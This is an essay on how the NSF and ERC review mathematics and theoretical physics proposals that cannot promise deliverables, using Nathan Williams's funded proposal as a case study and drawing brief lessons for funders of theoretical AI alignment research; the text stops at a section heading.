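# How funders of pure mathematics and theoretical physics judge proposals without deliverables, and what alignment funders can learn from them

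## What do mathematicians and theoretical physicists promise when they ask for money?

Pure mathematicians study numbers, shapes, symmetries and other abstract structures for their own sake, and they establish results by proof. Theoretical physicists use mathematics to explain how nature behaves, and other people do the experiments. Neither field needs much equipment. Researchers need time, salaries for students and some money for travel, which they get mainly from universities, government agencies and a few private foundations.

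Most applicants for research money can describe what they will deliver. A mathematician who wants three years of funding for an open problem cannot, because anyone sure of solving it would more or less have solved it already. Funders still choose among such applicants, and on a large scale. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, expects to make 400 to 600 awards from about $200 million under its current call for proposals, *MPS Mathematical Sciences Research Programs* (2026). It tells applicants that they need not promise a near-term product. Donors who fund theoretical work on AI safety have run into the same difficulty more recently and have less experience with it.

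Mathematicians and theoretical physicists leave out of their proposals what grant administrators call deliverables and milestones. A deliverable is a specified output that a grantee promises to hand over, such as a product, a dataset or a report. A milestone is a dated intermediate result by which a funder can check progress. Large collaborative projects use both. York University's *Glossary of Terms Horizon Europe* (2026), a guide to the European Union's research programme, gives software and prototypes as examples of deliverables, and a completed prototype or completed fieldwork as examples of milestones. Pure mathematics produces very little that would count as either. The University of Illinois' *Quick-Start Guide to NSF proposal preparation* offers a ready-made paragraph for purely theoretical projects, stating that the work will produce only journal articles, and no data, samples, software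 or teaching materials. The European Research Council, the EU's funder of basic research, does allow for deliverables, but its reporting guidelines list two types, one for research ethics and one for data management, and neither requires a grantee to prove a theorem.

### What a proposal contains

According to Rider University (2024), NSF applicants must explain what they want to do, why, how, how they will know if they succeed, and who might benefit. The University of Vienna's *ERC* advice page notes that reviewers ask why nobody has solved an old problem until now. Mathematicians usually answer by describing a problem, why it matters, some earlier results, the approach they plan to take, and a few partial results they hope to get if they can't solve the main problem.

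Few applicants make the outcome public, but Nathan Williams, who works on combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) at the University of Texas at Dallas, has posted his proposals online with their reviews. The NSF funded his *Project Description* (2022), which he submitted in September 2022.

The problem starts from a counting puzzle. Four points on a circle can be sorted into clusters in 15 ways, and if the points in each cluster are joined up, no two clusters cross in 14 of them. Two points give 2 noncrossing arrangements, three give 5, and four give 14. These are the Catalan numbers, which appear throughout mathematics. The arrangements of points on a circle correspond to one family of symmetry groups, the permutation groups. Other finite groups built from reflections have their own noncrossing arrangements and Catalan numbers. Mathematicians had confirmed the formula for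 these numbers for all such groups, but only by working through the classification case by case. They wanted a uniform proof, a single argument covering every group, which would show why the formula holds.

Williams and three colleagues found one in 2022. Their method replaces the arrangements with a geometric object, a braid variety, which is the set of solutions to certain equations. They count the solutions in a finite number system with *q* elements, and the count comes out as a polynomial in *q*. In the smallest example in the proposal it is

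(*q* − 1)³ + 2*q*(*q* − 1) = (*q* − 1)(*q*² + 1).

Removing the factor *q* − 1 and setting *q* equal to 1 in the rest gives 2, the number of noncrossing arrangements of two points. The general form of this calculation settled two problems that had been open for decades.

The earlier result also gives the proposal its line of attack, which matters a good deal to reviewers. Brennan (2007), in *NSF Proposal Preparation*, drew on two years as an NSF program officer to warn that proposing to solve one of the Millennium problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics, is not enough. The applicant must show the new idea and explore the difficulties in its way. Williams's idea had just worked once, and he proposes to apply it to harder cases, first other finite groups, where the tools already exist, then certain infinite groups, and then groups so general that he must write software before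 he can explore them. He states ten numbered problems and four conjectures, several with a fallback. For reflection groups over the complex numbers, for example, the easy first step is a calculation he can do group by group, and the harder second step would tie that calculation to actual arrangements.

### Commitments and hopes

A lawyer who read all this as a contract would find few promises in it.

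| Part of the plan | Williams's wording | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Computer search for interesting cases | "proposes to systematically search" | Commitment to an activity |
| Software for general groups | "a relatively easy task" | Commitment, with a guess at the effort and no date |
| Yearly online workshop for students | "intends to" | Commitment |
| Matching arrangements in one infinite family | "should have a beautiful solution" | Confident hope |
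| New results for general groups | "cautiously optimistic" | Hope |
| Finer invariants of the braid varieties | "highly speculative" | Hope, with a warning |

Williams commits only to effort. He can decide to search, code and run a workshop, but he can't control whether the theorems he is looking for exist. His numbered problems can mislead outsiders because they open with orders such as "Find a bijection" or "Show that these maps are bijections". Mathematicians phrase open questions this way, and nobody in the field would read them as promises to finish by 2026. He commits to even less when he states a conjecture, since he says what he believes to be true and leaves open who will prove it.

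A panel and a program officer judged Williams's proposal for the NSF. A panel is a group of researchers who discuss and rank a batch of proposals together. A program officer is a staff scientist who chooses the reviewers and recommends which proposals to fund. The National Science Foundation's *NSF 2022 Panel Summary* concluded that "interesting results can be expected", but did not specify which. The program officer then recommended $210,000 over three years, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF 2022 Officer Summary* (2023). Williams had asked for $458,824, partly to support two graduate students, and nobody could have said which theorems the other $248,824 would have led to.

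Williams persuaded the reviewers mostly with his track record, meaning the research a person has already produced, judged by its quality. One reviewer wrote in the National Science Foundation's *NSF 2022 Reviews* that the recent success "lends a lot of plausibility" to the rest. Reputation is what other researchers think of a person, as shown in letters, prizes, invitations and posts. Williams offers some evidence of that too, including an editorship and a list of invited lectures. Researchers with a strong track record usually also have a strong reputation, so it is hard to tell which one a reviewer is responding to.

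Clader (2021), in *Communicating Mathematics in a Research Proposal*, calls past work "a supporting player" and tells applicants that the future research is the real subject. Williams's history partly supports her view. In 2018 he asked the NSF to fund a different project on braid groups. The panel agreed that he was building a strong track record but placed the proposal in its lowest category because it was narrow and short on specifics, as the program officer explained in the National Science Foundation's *NSF 2018 Officer Summary* (2019). One reviewer, in the National Science Foundation's *NSF 2018 Reviews*, objected that the proposal went straight for its final goal. The reviewer had expected half a dozen or more intermediate results or special cases, but did not ask for dates.

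The 2022 proposal has many intermediate goals, but it also builds on a breakthrough that the 2018 proposal lacked, so we can't tell from comparing them whether the goals or the breakthrough won the funding. Williams lists six declined NSF proposals before the successful one.

### Why milestones fit badly

A competent manager can estimate how long it will take to build a prototype or complete a season of fieldwork, but doesn't know whether a conjecture can be proved at all. Williams had tested one of his conjectures by computer in four cases, which is encouraging but doesn't prove it. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, as part of a more general claim, that four positive fifth powers never add up to a fifth power. In 1966 a computer search by Lander and Parkin found a counterexample, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. There are also statements that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither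 prove nor refute, such as the continuum hypothesis, which is about the sizes of infinite sets.

Even if a statement is true and provable, no one knows how long the proof will take. In 2013 Williams conjectured a way to match noncrossing arrangements with nonnesting ones, a pairing that mathematicians had sought since the late 1990s. By 2022 he and his coauthors had checked it exhaustively for groups up to a certain size and proved the basic case for one family. That is respectable progress, but a grant that promised to "complete the proof by month 24" would have counted as a failure. Even work on known theorems can be hard to schedule. In a November 2025 forum thread, the student Gregory Wickham asked for advice on an NSF application to translate existing mathematics into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. He did not see how to offer a convincingly specific plan when he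 could hardly estimate the time. Nuccio (2025) replied with the example of a successful French grant for similar work, so at least one funder evidently tolerates the uncertainty.

A failed attempt at a problem can also lead to something better than a solution. For about two thousand years, geometers tried to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. They failed because no derivation exists, but their attempts led to non-Euclidean geometry, and Einstein needed later forms of it for general relativity. Smaller unplanned results are common. *Partial Resolutions and Noncrossing Combinatorics* (Trinh and Williams, 2026) extends the 2022 method and also derives new formulas for a polynomial that mathematicians use to tell knots apart. None of the fourteen problems and conjectures in the funded proposal is about knots, so a funder who judged the work only against that list would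 give the knot formulas no credit.

In an extreme case, Ben Webster says in *Application Materials* that he did none of the research in the statement he wrote for his 2006–07 job search. The statement, which he has posted, brought him an NSF fellowship, an instructorship at MIT and a year at the Institute for Advanced Study. This is one half-joking anecdote, and a job applicant's statement binds its author less than a grant proposal does. But since Webster didn't carry out the research, the statement's value seems to have been as evidence of how he thought.

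Dates, reports and measures of success still help a funder notice a grantee who has stopped working. Williams could have given dates for the software and the workshop. Van der Pas (2025) tells Dutch mathematicians in *Applying for an ERC grant* that ERC reviewers ask whether an applicant's timescales are adequate and justified. The NSF requires annual reports, and the measures of success in its 2026 call include publications and students supported. But making money depend on proving theorems by set dates would do harm, because applicants would have good reason to propose theorems that were already half proved.

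Theoretical physicists share these troubles and have one more. A finished proof settles its question, but an error-free calculation in physics can still fail to describe the world, and the experiment that would test it may be decades away. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off faint thermal radiation. Half a century later, nobody had observed it coming from a real black hole. Most physicists accept the result anyway, because several independent derivations agree on it and because it explains why the laws of black holes so closely resemble the laws of thermodynamics. Panels in theoretical physics have to rely on this kind of consistency and explanatory power, often for a researcher's entire career.

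### Projects, persons and residencies

Funders can respond by asking for less of a plan. A project grant funds a described piece of research, a person award funds a researcher who is free to choose what to work on, and a residency funds a stay at an institute with time free for research. The further a funder moves from project grants towards person awards and residencies, the less applicants have to promise and the more the decision depends on their track record and reputation.

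The NSF makes project grants, and Brennan reminds grantees that they must spend the money in accord with the project's objectives. The ERC also makes project grants, of up to €2.5 million over five years for a single researcher, but its panels assess the investigator's creativity and ability as well as the project. The Simons Foundation, a private foundation in New York, funds people rather than projects, through awards to mathematicians and theoretical scientists it names as Simons Investigators. The Institute for Advanced Study, in Princeton, offers residencies to visiting members and permanent posts to a small faculty.

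### Theoretical alignment research

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In much of this work, researchers run experiments in which they train a model, change something, and measure how its behaviour shifts. Theoretical alignment research is the mathematical or conceptual part, where experiments are not the main evidence. Some theorists, for example, try to define corrigibility precisely, which is the property of a capable system that accepts correction or shutdown without working around it. Others ask how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove, or whether any general method could get a model to report what it knows when a false answer would please its users more.

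An applicant with such a question is in much the same position as Williams. Nobody knows whether a satisfactory definition of corrigibility exists, so nobody can schedule its discovery. A proof that several reasonable requirements contradict one another might be more valuable than the definition the applicant set out to find. As in physics, some of the theory can't yet be tested, because it concerns systems more capable than any yet built. Until such systems exist, funders must judge it largely on whether it is consistent and what it explains. They also have to consider something a mathematics panel doesn't, which is whether a theorem's definitions fit the real AI system, because even a correct theorem is useful only if they do.

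## How does the US National Science Foundation rank mathematics proposals?

Williams's 2022 proposal entered a crowded competition. In the late 2010s the NSF's mathematics division received about 3,000 proposals a year, and its core programs, which cover fields such as number theory, topology and probability, funded roughly 30% of the proposals they received. Both figures come from the NSF's *Report of the 2020 Committee of Visitors* (2020). A committee of visitors is a group of outside experts whom the NSF invites about every four years to audit a grant program. The 2020 committee's 36 members, mostly from universities, examined the years 2016 to 2019. They could read the confidential files on proposals, so they could compare the rules with what reviewers did.

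### From submission to decision

A program officer first checks that a proposal is complete and follows the rules, and may return it without review if not. The officer then invites reviewers who know the field, but many decline. In 2020 each officer handled more than 100 proposals. A reviewer with a conflict of interest, such as a close collaborator of the applicant, must leave the room while the panel discusses that proposal. In a few small specialties every expert on the panel had a conflict, and the visitors wanted the NSF to get at least one outside written review in such cases.

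In the panels that the visitors described, at least three reviewers assessed each proposal in writing and rated it from Poor to Excellent. They judged it on intellectual merit and broader impacts, the two criteria the NSF still uses. The NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions* defines intellectual merit as a project's potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts as its potential to benefit society. Williams's online workshop for students falls under broader impacts.

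Five questions help reviewers apply the criteria: how far the work could advance knowledge or benefit society, whether its ideas are creative or potentially transformative, whether the plan is well reasoned and includes some way to assess success, how well qualified the applicant is, and whether the applicant has adequate resources. So a reviewer who considers an applicant's track record is following the rules. But only one of the five questions is about qualifications, and nothing in the list suggests that strong qualifications make up for a bad plan.

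In practice the two criteria don't count equally. The visitors found that nearly all reviewers discussed intellectual merit, and that some panelists based their decisions on it even when the broader impacts were lacking. Others gave credit for activities that were part of any professor's job. Reviewers may not know what "broader impacts" means. The NSF's *Merit Review For a Changing Landscape* (2025) reports a survey in which 96% of respondents found intellectual merit clear, but only 53% found broader impacts clear.

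A panel, often of 10 to 20 people, then discusses the proposals and ranks them against one another, although not every member has read every proposal. The discussion helps because one mathematician's "Excellent" may be another's "Very Good", and the visitors found that panels often reconciled such differences. The program officers said that someone reads each panel summary to all the members and asks for objections before filing it. Panels in computational mathematics, by contrast, skipped any proposal without at least one rating of "Very Good" or better, and sorted the rest only into competitive and not competitive.

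A program may run several panels, so one panel's ranking doesn't settle which proposals get funded. Suppose two panels each rank 40 proposals and the program can afford 24. Taking the top 12 from each would be fair only if the two batches were equally good. In most programs the officers therefore hold a meeting, called equalization, to compare proposals from different panels. The NSF's *Response of Division of Mathematical Sciences to the 2020 Committee of Visitors* describes this as a comparison within one program. The committee described a somewhat wider discussion, in which officers also considered the division's priorities and could ask another program to share the cost of an award.

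Equalization gives program officers considerable influence. They try to support different subfields, regions and types of institution, along with early-career researchers and unusually innovative work. The visitors liked the process and said that officers sometimes used it to rescue proposals from underrepresented applicants whom reviewers had underrated. But the visitors found little explanation in the records of why one proposal was chosen over another, and asked for explicit guiding principles.

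Finally, the program officer writes an analysis of the reviews and recommends a decision. As of 2024, a division director usually gave the final scientific approval, and the NSF sent applicants the reviews, without the reviewers' names, and any panel summary. Outside the statistics program, the typical mathematics program paid successful applicants between 62% and 75% of what they requested. The statistics program paid only 50%, apparently so that it could fund a larger share of its applicants. Williams got 46% of his request a few years later.

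### How much depends on the panel

Many good proposals fail, and the visitors saw applicants turned down despite several ratings of Excellent or Very Good. They also noticed that grades had bunched together at the top. When a program can fund three proposals in ten and reviewers rate many more as very good, small differences in taste can decide who gets a grant. The visitors who read the files in analysis, mathematical biology and statistics, where the success rate was nearer 25%, worried about subjective decisions near the cutoff, but thought reviewers mostly agreed about the very best proposals.

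The visitors who covered algebra and combinatorics suggested giving the same set of proposals to two separate panels. Applicants could trust the ranking if both panels picked nearly the same winners, but if they picked quite different winners from the middle of the list, the NSF would know that its selection there was partly random. The NSF's published response doesn't take up this idea.

An applicant who revises a declined proposal faces the same uncertainty. The new version goes to new reviewers, who may read the criteria differently, and NSF staff said they cannot show a panel the reviews of an earlier version. A later success is therefore weak evidence that the earlier reviewers were wrong or that the revisions helped.

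Theoretical physicists who apply to the NSF face the same two criteria, but their programs are organised differently. Theorists share a budget with people who build and run detectors, while most pure mathematicians compete with others who also mainly need time and students. The NSF's *Report of the 2023 Committee of Visitors* (2023), an audit of physics, has a separate chapter on particle and cosmology theory but treats nuclear theory and nuclear experiments together. Someone who proves theorems about the equations of physics can instead apply to the mathematics program in analysis, which covers mathematical physics, and have mathematicians judge the proposal.

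### What the auditors found about record and status

The 2020 committee's subgroup for algebra, number theory, combinatorics and computational mathematics found a few odd cases in the files it read. Reviewers had said these proposals were very poorly written, had poor broader impacts, or contained mistakes. The panels still highly recommended them for funding, "seemingly solely on the prior record" of the applicant. The visitors called this unfair to junior researchers, who would probably have received a "Do not recommend" for the same proposal.

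Another subgroup, which covered applied mathematics, logic, probability, geometric analysis and topology, made a similar complaint. Its members wrote that reviewers often considered an applicant's record when judging intellectual merit, that a record is closely linked to status in the community, and that reviewers sometimes let status make up for weaknesses in the proposal. A record of good theorems is evidence that someone can prove theorems, but status is less direct evidence, since a person can get it partly from a famous supervisor or a post at a famous department.

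The visitors said "a few" proposals and gave no count, so we can't tell from the report whether this happened in one case in a hundred or one in ten. They inferred the panels' reasons from written files and did not hear the discussions. A panelist may have known, for instance, that the mistake was easy to fix. No junior researcher submitted the same proposal, so the claim about unequal treatment is an informed guess.

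Other evidence shows that the panels weren't simply giving the money to the most senior people. Among the 20 top-ranked proposals in two panels, most came from people within ten years of their doctorates, and only four or five from people who had held theirs for 15 years or more. In another panel, early-career researchers won five of nine awards. Officers often turned down research that they had supported for several cycles, because strong applicants without NSF funding had entered the competition. One visitor worried that senior mathematicians would be the ones to give up. None of this rules out a reliance on record, since a young mathematician can have an outstanding one.

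The NSF makes project grants and asks every applicant for a well-reasoned plan. If some people can succeed without one, they are in effect receiving person awards, and other applicants don't know that some of their competitors are judged this way. What the panels did can still be defended. If a mathematician has solved four hard problems and writes a careless proposal for a fifth, the four solutions may well be better evidence for a funder than the carelessness. Whether they are depends on how well a record predicts later research, which is an empirical question. A funder that wants to fund people rather than projects could say so and invite everyone to compete on those terms.

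The subgroup that complained about status also criticised how some reviewers treated the mathematics. Some hardly commented on it. Others objected in such detail that they seemed to expect a proof of the conjecture the applicant was proposing to study. The visitors warned that this could lead applicants to "play it safe" and avoid potentially transformative work. An applicant who expects such a reviewer can sensibly either choose an easier problem or do most of the work before applying. In the second case, the grant pays for past research, and the researcher can quietly use the money to start on the next problem.

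The two habits could make each other worse, although the visitors did not draw the connection. If well-known applicants can succeed with a vague plan while others must come close to a proof, the people with the weakest records have the most reason to propose safe work. That would make it harder for them to build a record that lets them take risks. I expect this would matter most for applicants who have changed fields or work on unfashionable questions.

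Still, the NSF did fund ambitious work in these years. The same visitors praised grantees' progress on minimal surfaces, the mathematical relatives of soap films. That progress led to a proof of Yau's conjecture that every closed three-dimensional space contains infinitely many minimal surfaces. The visitors who covered algebra and combinatorics also reported that some high-risk proposals had led to spectacular results. However, the committee selected these examples for their success, and there is no matching list of the bold proposals that panels rejected.

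The NSF replied to the committee's six main recommendations. Its mathematics staff promised to look at better guidance for reviewers, more consistent explanations of decisions, and formal principles for equalization. They forwarded a suggestion about numerical ratings to the agency's policy office. They did not mention the findings about record and status, or the reviewers who seemed to want a proof, possibly because those points were in the subgroups' chapters and not among the six recommendations.

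A later committee has also audited mathematics. The Federal Register's *Advisory Committee for Mathematical and Physical Sciences; Notice of Meeting* (2024) lists its report on the agenda for 31 October 2024 but gives only the report's title, so we can't tell from it whether the problem of status had persisted. The NSF has since changed several of the procedures that both committees were set up to examine.

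### Fewer reviews since December 2025

In late 2025 the NSF had a backlog because a 43-day government shutdown had forced it to cancel panels and it had lost many of its staff. Cobb (2026) reported in *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* that by February 2026 the agency had 65% as many staff as a year earlier. It also had to commit as much of its 2026 budget as possible by the end of September. On 1 December 2025 the director's office sent staff a memorandum, *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (NSF, 2025), with quicker procedures for the whole agency.

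| Procedure | Before | Since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of reviews | Three, or a written reason for having fewer | Two, with no reason needed |
| Skipping the panel discussion | Allowed for declining weak proposals | Allowed for funding strong ones too |
| Panelists' right to ask for a discussion of a skipped proposal | Yes | No |
| Panel summary | Comments on both criteria | Usually three to five sentences, with no need to cover each criterion |
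| Cutting all budgets in order to fund more proposals | Some programs did this | Forbidden as a general policy |

An NSF employee, including the officer in charge of the proposal, may write one of the two reviews. The memorandum limits this to "rare circumstances" in which the officer has tried and failed to get two outside reviews. The employee must know the subject and have no conflict of interest. McKenzie (2026) pointed out in *FYI science policy briefs* that some applicants will therefore have only one reviewer from outside the NSF.

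The public version of the rule, published a week later, is looser. An introductory sentence in the NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) allows one internal review. But the new text of the rule requires two reviewers and says NSF staff can conduct the reviews, without limiting internal reviews to one or to rare circumstances.

The NSF still uses panels to review mathematics proposals. In its August 2026 call, NSF 26-520, it still sets target dates so that applications can reach the right panel cycle. It promises at least two primary reviewers for each research proposal, and says elsewhere in the call that three or more outside experts will review most proposals. But it also reserves the right to use written reviews alone, or internal review. A typical mathematics proposal may well be reviewed much as before, but applicants can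 no longer count on it.

### What program officers can now do

Luo and Berkowitz lead the part of the NSF that includes mathematics, where the former divisions are now sections. In *A message from NSF MPS leadership on reorganization and merit review changes*, they presented the new procedures as flexibility for program officers, with the same criteria as before. There is a reasonable case for this flexibility. A good officer reads hundreds of reviews, goes to conferences and knows which reviewers are always harsh, and so can back a strange idea that a panel would have placed safely in the middle. The visitors who read the algebra and combinatorics files also thought that officers' analyses were generally better than panel summaries, which were better than individual reviews.

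But skipping panels is also a worry, because individual reviews were the weakest part of the process and an officer who funds a proposal without a panel relies on them more heavily. Each review also matters more when there are only two. If reviewers make independent errors of about the same size, the typical error in the average of *n* ratings is proportional to 1/√*n*, so going from three reviews to two multiplies it by √(3/2), an increase of about 22%. Reviewers also share some prejudices, which averaging doesn't remove however many reviewers there are. Discussion sometimes can, if one panelist has noticed a gap in the argument or knows that an applicant's best paper was mostly the work of a coauthor.

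It isn't clear whether the changes will make status matter more. A famous applicant who gets two quick ratings of Excellent can now receive a grant before anyone has raised an objection. But panels recommended the badly written proposals in 2016–2019, so they don't reliably prevent reputation from influencing decisions. A lot depends on the officer, who can now more easily act on either a suspicion of big names or an admiration for them.

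Outsiders will find it harder to tell which is happening. The visitors noticed the problem because the files contained sharp criticism next to a strong recommendation. Panels now write a few sentences giving the main reason for their recommendation and any significant disagreement. If they leave out the criticism, the next committee will have to find it in the individual reviews, of which there may be only two. Short summaries save overworked people time, but an agency that gives its officers more discretion would ideally keep better records of how they use it.

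Although program officers are now less bound by panels, their superiors have a stronger check on them. In August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order under which senior political appointees review new federal grants and peer reviewers' advice is not binding. The NSF's memorandum cites this order when it requires the agency's Chief Science Officer to sign off on conference grants, and its wording suggests that other awards need the same signature.

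### Measures of success without promised results

Mathematicians may reasonably find NSF 26-520 confusing. It says that they need not promise a near-term product and that the NSF especially wants ambitious and potentially transformative research, but also that proposals should advance one or more "measures of success". These are publications or other scholarly outputs, better educational outcomes, the number of students and postdocs supported, students trained in a critical area, data sets, and new technologies or techniques.

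The two statements are compatible because an applicant can expect to publish papers without knowing which theorems will be in them. The call sets no dates or minimum numbers, and one measure is enough, so a mathematician with no students and no data can satisfy the call by publishing. Williams's paper would have counted, although its knot formulas were unplanned.

This makes the measures easy to accept, but they don't measure quality well. Ten routine papers count for more than one paper that changes a field, and a mathematician who spends three years on a single hard problem may have nothing to count. The numbers give NSF officers a useful and easy way to check that a grantee has been active. But if officers begin to rank proposals by expected papers and students, applicants will have another reason to choose safe projects, in addition to satisfying the reviewers who want to see a proof.

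In its call, the NSF gives some encouragement to longer attempts by inviting requests for up to five years of support where the research would benefit, up from the three years typical in 2016–2019. It also encourages applicants to use AI and computer-checked proofs where appropriate, which raises the question of what funders will be able to learn about an author from a publication.

### How many awards in 2026?

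The NSF expects to make 400 to 600 awards from about $200 million, an average of $333,000 to $500,000 each. That is considerably more than Williams received, but the total includes small grants for conferences as well as grants for research groups and training programs, which are larger than a typical grant to one person. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a single mathematician will get.

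The number of awards may matter more. If about 3,000 proposals still arrived each year, 400 to 600 awards would mean a success rate of 13% to 20%. This is rough because the call leaves out some kinds of mathematics award and doesn't state whether the estimate is for one year. PolicyRisk's *Math Sciences Review Panel Gets Predictable Renewal* (2026), a summary of a government notice from May, gives a higher funding forecast of $331 million for the mathematics grants that the NSF's review panels were expected to recommend in the fiscal year. Both figures are predictions, not counts of awards.

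Two of the new financial rules could reduce the number of grants even if the budget stays the same. Programs used to spread their money by trimming every grant's budget, but the December memorandum tells them to stop making these across-the-board cuts. Larger grants help the recipients but leave less money for other proposals. The NSF also now prefers to set aside the full cost of a grant at the start instead of paying in yearly instalments, so for a few years the same budget has to cover both the full cost of new grants and the remaining instalments on old ones.

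Paying in full at the start ought to suit theorists, who want several years in which nobody asks them for results. But the NSF warns applicants under NSF 26-520 that their awards may include a "termination for convenience" clause, which would let the government end a grant early even if the researcher had done nothing wrong. A mathematician who wins five years of funding for an ambitious plan therefore might not have five years to carry it out. When two proposals are equally good, the NSF may also prefer the institution with lower overhead charges.

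## How does the European Research Council judge ambition and risk?

The ERC judges proposals on a single criterion, excellence, so Williams would not have to explain how his research would benefit society, as he did for the NSF. Leptin writes in *Evaluation of research proposals*, her report as ERC president on the changes for 2024, that counting economic or social benefits would put curiosity-driven research at a disadvantage. The Scientific Council, the researchers who set the ERC's rules, quickly agreed on this.

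The grants are also much larger. Under the ERC's (2026) rules for its 2027 competitions, a Starting Grant is worth up to €1.5 million over five years and is open to people within ten years of their doctorate. Consolidator Grants, for people five to fifteen years after their doctorate, are worth up to €2 million, and Advanced Grants, for established researchers, are worth up to €2.5 million. Grantees must spend 30% to 50% of their working time on the project, depending on the grant. Mathematicians don't have to build a large group to justify the money, since the ERC accepts that a "team" in their field may be one person.

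### What the panel reads

Applicants submit the whole proposal at once and choose a panel. Pure mathematicians usually choose PE1, which covers all of mathematics, including statistics and mathematical physics. Theoretical physicists who study particles and forces normally choose PE2, "Fundamental Constituents of Matter", where they compete with experimenters. Both panels follow the same steps and ask the same questions. According to the ERC's *Guide for Peer Reviewers* (2022), a panel had a chair and 11 to 17 members, who were expected to judge partly as generalists. A number theorist applying to PE1 is therefore writing partly for statisticians, and a string theorist applying to PE2 is writing partly for experimenters.

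At Step 1 the panel sees only Part I of the proposal, which is five pages long, and a CV and track record of up to four pages. Part I explains the question, why it matters and the general approach. Three reviewers normally read it and score the project from 1 (non-competitive) to 5 (outstanding). The panel then meets and gives each proposal one of four grades:

- **A invited**: excellent, and ranked high enough for Step 2.
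- **A not invited**: excellent, but ranked too low for Step 2.
- **B**: high quality, but not good enough for Step 2.
- **C**: not of sufficient quality.

A panel can take at most 44 proposals to Step 2. It then reads the rest of each application, including Part II, which has seven pages on methods, work plan, risks and contingency plans. Outside specialists send written reviews. The panel also interviews each applicant by video for about 30 minutes, according to the ERC's *Information for Applicants to the Starting and Consolidator Grant Calls* (2026). The applicant presents the project and then answers questions, some of which may be about the budget. The final grade is A or B, and the ERC funds the A proposals in order of rank until the money runs out.

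In the 2026 Starting Grant competition, the ERC (2026) received 1,971 proposals in the physical sciences and engineering and funded 169. Eleven panels judged the proposals, so the average panel received about 179 and funded about 15. Panels could interview only a quarter of their applicants, so they rejected at least three-quarters without an interview, after reading nine pages or fewer about each.

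The success rate for Starting Grants across all fields was 8.8% in 2026, down from 12.2% in 2025 and 14.8% in 2023, as Science|Business reported. The ERC (2026) funded 9.6% of proposals in its latest Advanced Grant competition. Its statistics for these two rounds don't give the number of applicants to each panel. But the ERC sets each panel's budget in proportion to the money its applicants request, to keep success rates similar, so the rates for PE1 and PE2 were probably both near 9%. Between 2014 and 2020, according to the ERC (2022), the mathematics panel, PE1, funded 231 of 1,836 applications, or about 12.6%.

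### Judging the idea before the method

Before the 2026 competitions, the ERC asked reviewers at Step 1 how feasible the approach was. Van der Pas still listed that question in her May 2025 advice to applicants. *Changes to the ERC evaluation procedures* (Leptin, 2025) gives two reasons why the ERC removed it. Panelists had complained that they couldn't judge feasibility without the detailed methods, which they saw only at Step 2. Discussing feasibility also tended to make panels too conservative, so they rejected risky proposals before anyone had examined them properly.

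Reviewers at Step 1 now ask whether the scientific questions are important, whether the objectives are ambitious, whether the project will advance knowledge, and whether the approach is "scientifically convincing". At Step 2 they also ask whether the methods suit the goals and whether the timescales and resources are adequate.

Some panelists objected that applicants could now get through by naming an important problem without a good way to solve it, the weakness Brennan had warned NSF applicants about. Leptin conceded that this could happen in mathematics. She answered that applicants must still describe their overall approach at Step 1, and that the "good idea" in a proposal is often a way to solve a known problem. She wanted panels to postpone only the details, such as whether a ship is available for an expedition or a survey has the right questions.

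This distinction works better for oceanographers than for mathematicians. An oceanographer can have an excellent idea but lack the ship needed to carry it out, whereas the feasibility of a mathematics project depends almost entirely on whether the idea works. A panelist in PE1 who doubts a proof strategy can still call it unconvincing at Step 1, and one who doubts the applicant can still give a low rating for the "capacity to successfully execute the project". The reform has probably made less difference in PE1 than in fields with complicated logistics.

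A second change may help unusual mathematics more. Panels used to discuss every proposal at Step 1, but to save time the ERC let them skip any that every reviewer had marked 3.5 or lower. Leptin reported an analysis of 23,459 applications from 2021 to 2024, in which only 34 proposals with such marks had reached Step 2 and none had won a grant. Because the rule depends on the highest mark, a panel could skip a proposal with three marks of 3.5 but had to discuss one with marks of 4.5, 4 and 2, which has the same average. One enthusiastic reviewer could therefore get a proposal discussed even if another disliked it, and Leptin mentioned the view that such divisive proposals are more likely to lead to breakthroughs. For 2027 the ERC tells applicants that each panel will choose its own threshold, so this protection may vary.

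The ERC also limits what a grantee loses if the research fails. It pays Advanced Grants as a lump sum for work the grantee has carried out and reported, whether or not the project succeeds, so a mathematician who spends five years on a conjecture without proving it keeps the money.

### Why the ERC dropped "high-risk, high-gain"

The ERC used to describe the research it wanted as "high-risk, high-gain". According to Leptin, people often invoked the phrase to discourage panels from conservative choices. Panels need some such encouragement to take risks, because everyone can see when a bold project they backed fails, but nobody finds out what a rejected project would have achieved.

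For the 2024 competitions, the Scientific Council dropped the phrase from its evaluation guidance because it found the combination confusing. A project can be groundbreaking and still have a fairly high chance of success, since the researcher may already have preliminary data supporting the new approach. The Council preferred the words "ambitious", "creative" and "original". It also stopped asking reviewers whether a project would develop new methods, because a project can solve an important problem with old methods or develop new ones for a trivial problem.

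The Council is right that risk is not a merit in itself. Suppose two applicants want to prove the same theorem, one with a 10% chance of success and the other with a 60% chance. A panel that looked for high risk would have a reason to prefer the first, which would be silly. Williams's 2022 proposal to the NSF was ambitious, but its odds were good because his method had already settled two old problems.

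But panels also have to compare projects with different aims. Suppose one project has a 10% chance of a result worth 100 units, and another has a 90% chance of a result worth 8. The first is worth 10 units on average and the second 7.2, but the second is much more likely to give the funder something to report. A panelist could cite "high-risk, high-gain" to argue for the first project. "Ambitious" supports it too, but less directly, because the word doesn't imply that a good portfolio includes failures. Some observers saw a political motive for the change, as in Research Professional News' *ERC's changed motto may be a canny pitch to cautious politicians*.

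The ERC still wants to fund risky research, and lists "high-risk" research among its objectives for 2027. Leptin wrote that the possibility of failure is inherent in frontier research, because nobody can predict the results. She argued for removing feasibility from Step 1 on the grounds that panels were rejecting the risky projects the ERC wants to fund. But none of the questions put to reviewers in the main competitions mentions risk. Applicants explain in Part II how they will manage it. A panel can therefore follow the rules and still fund only ambitious proposals that are fairly likely to work.

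In mathematics, the nearest thing to preliminary data is a proved special case, or a conjecture checked by computer. If panels ask for too much of this, they will favour people who have already done most of the work. The NSF reviewers who seemed to expect a proof may have favoured such people.

### A number for the project, words for the applicant

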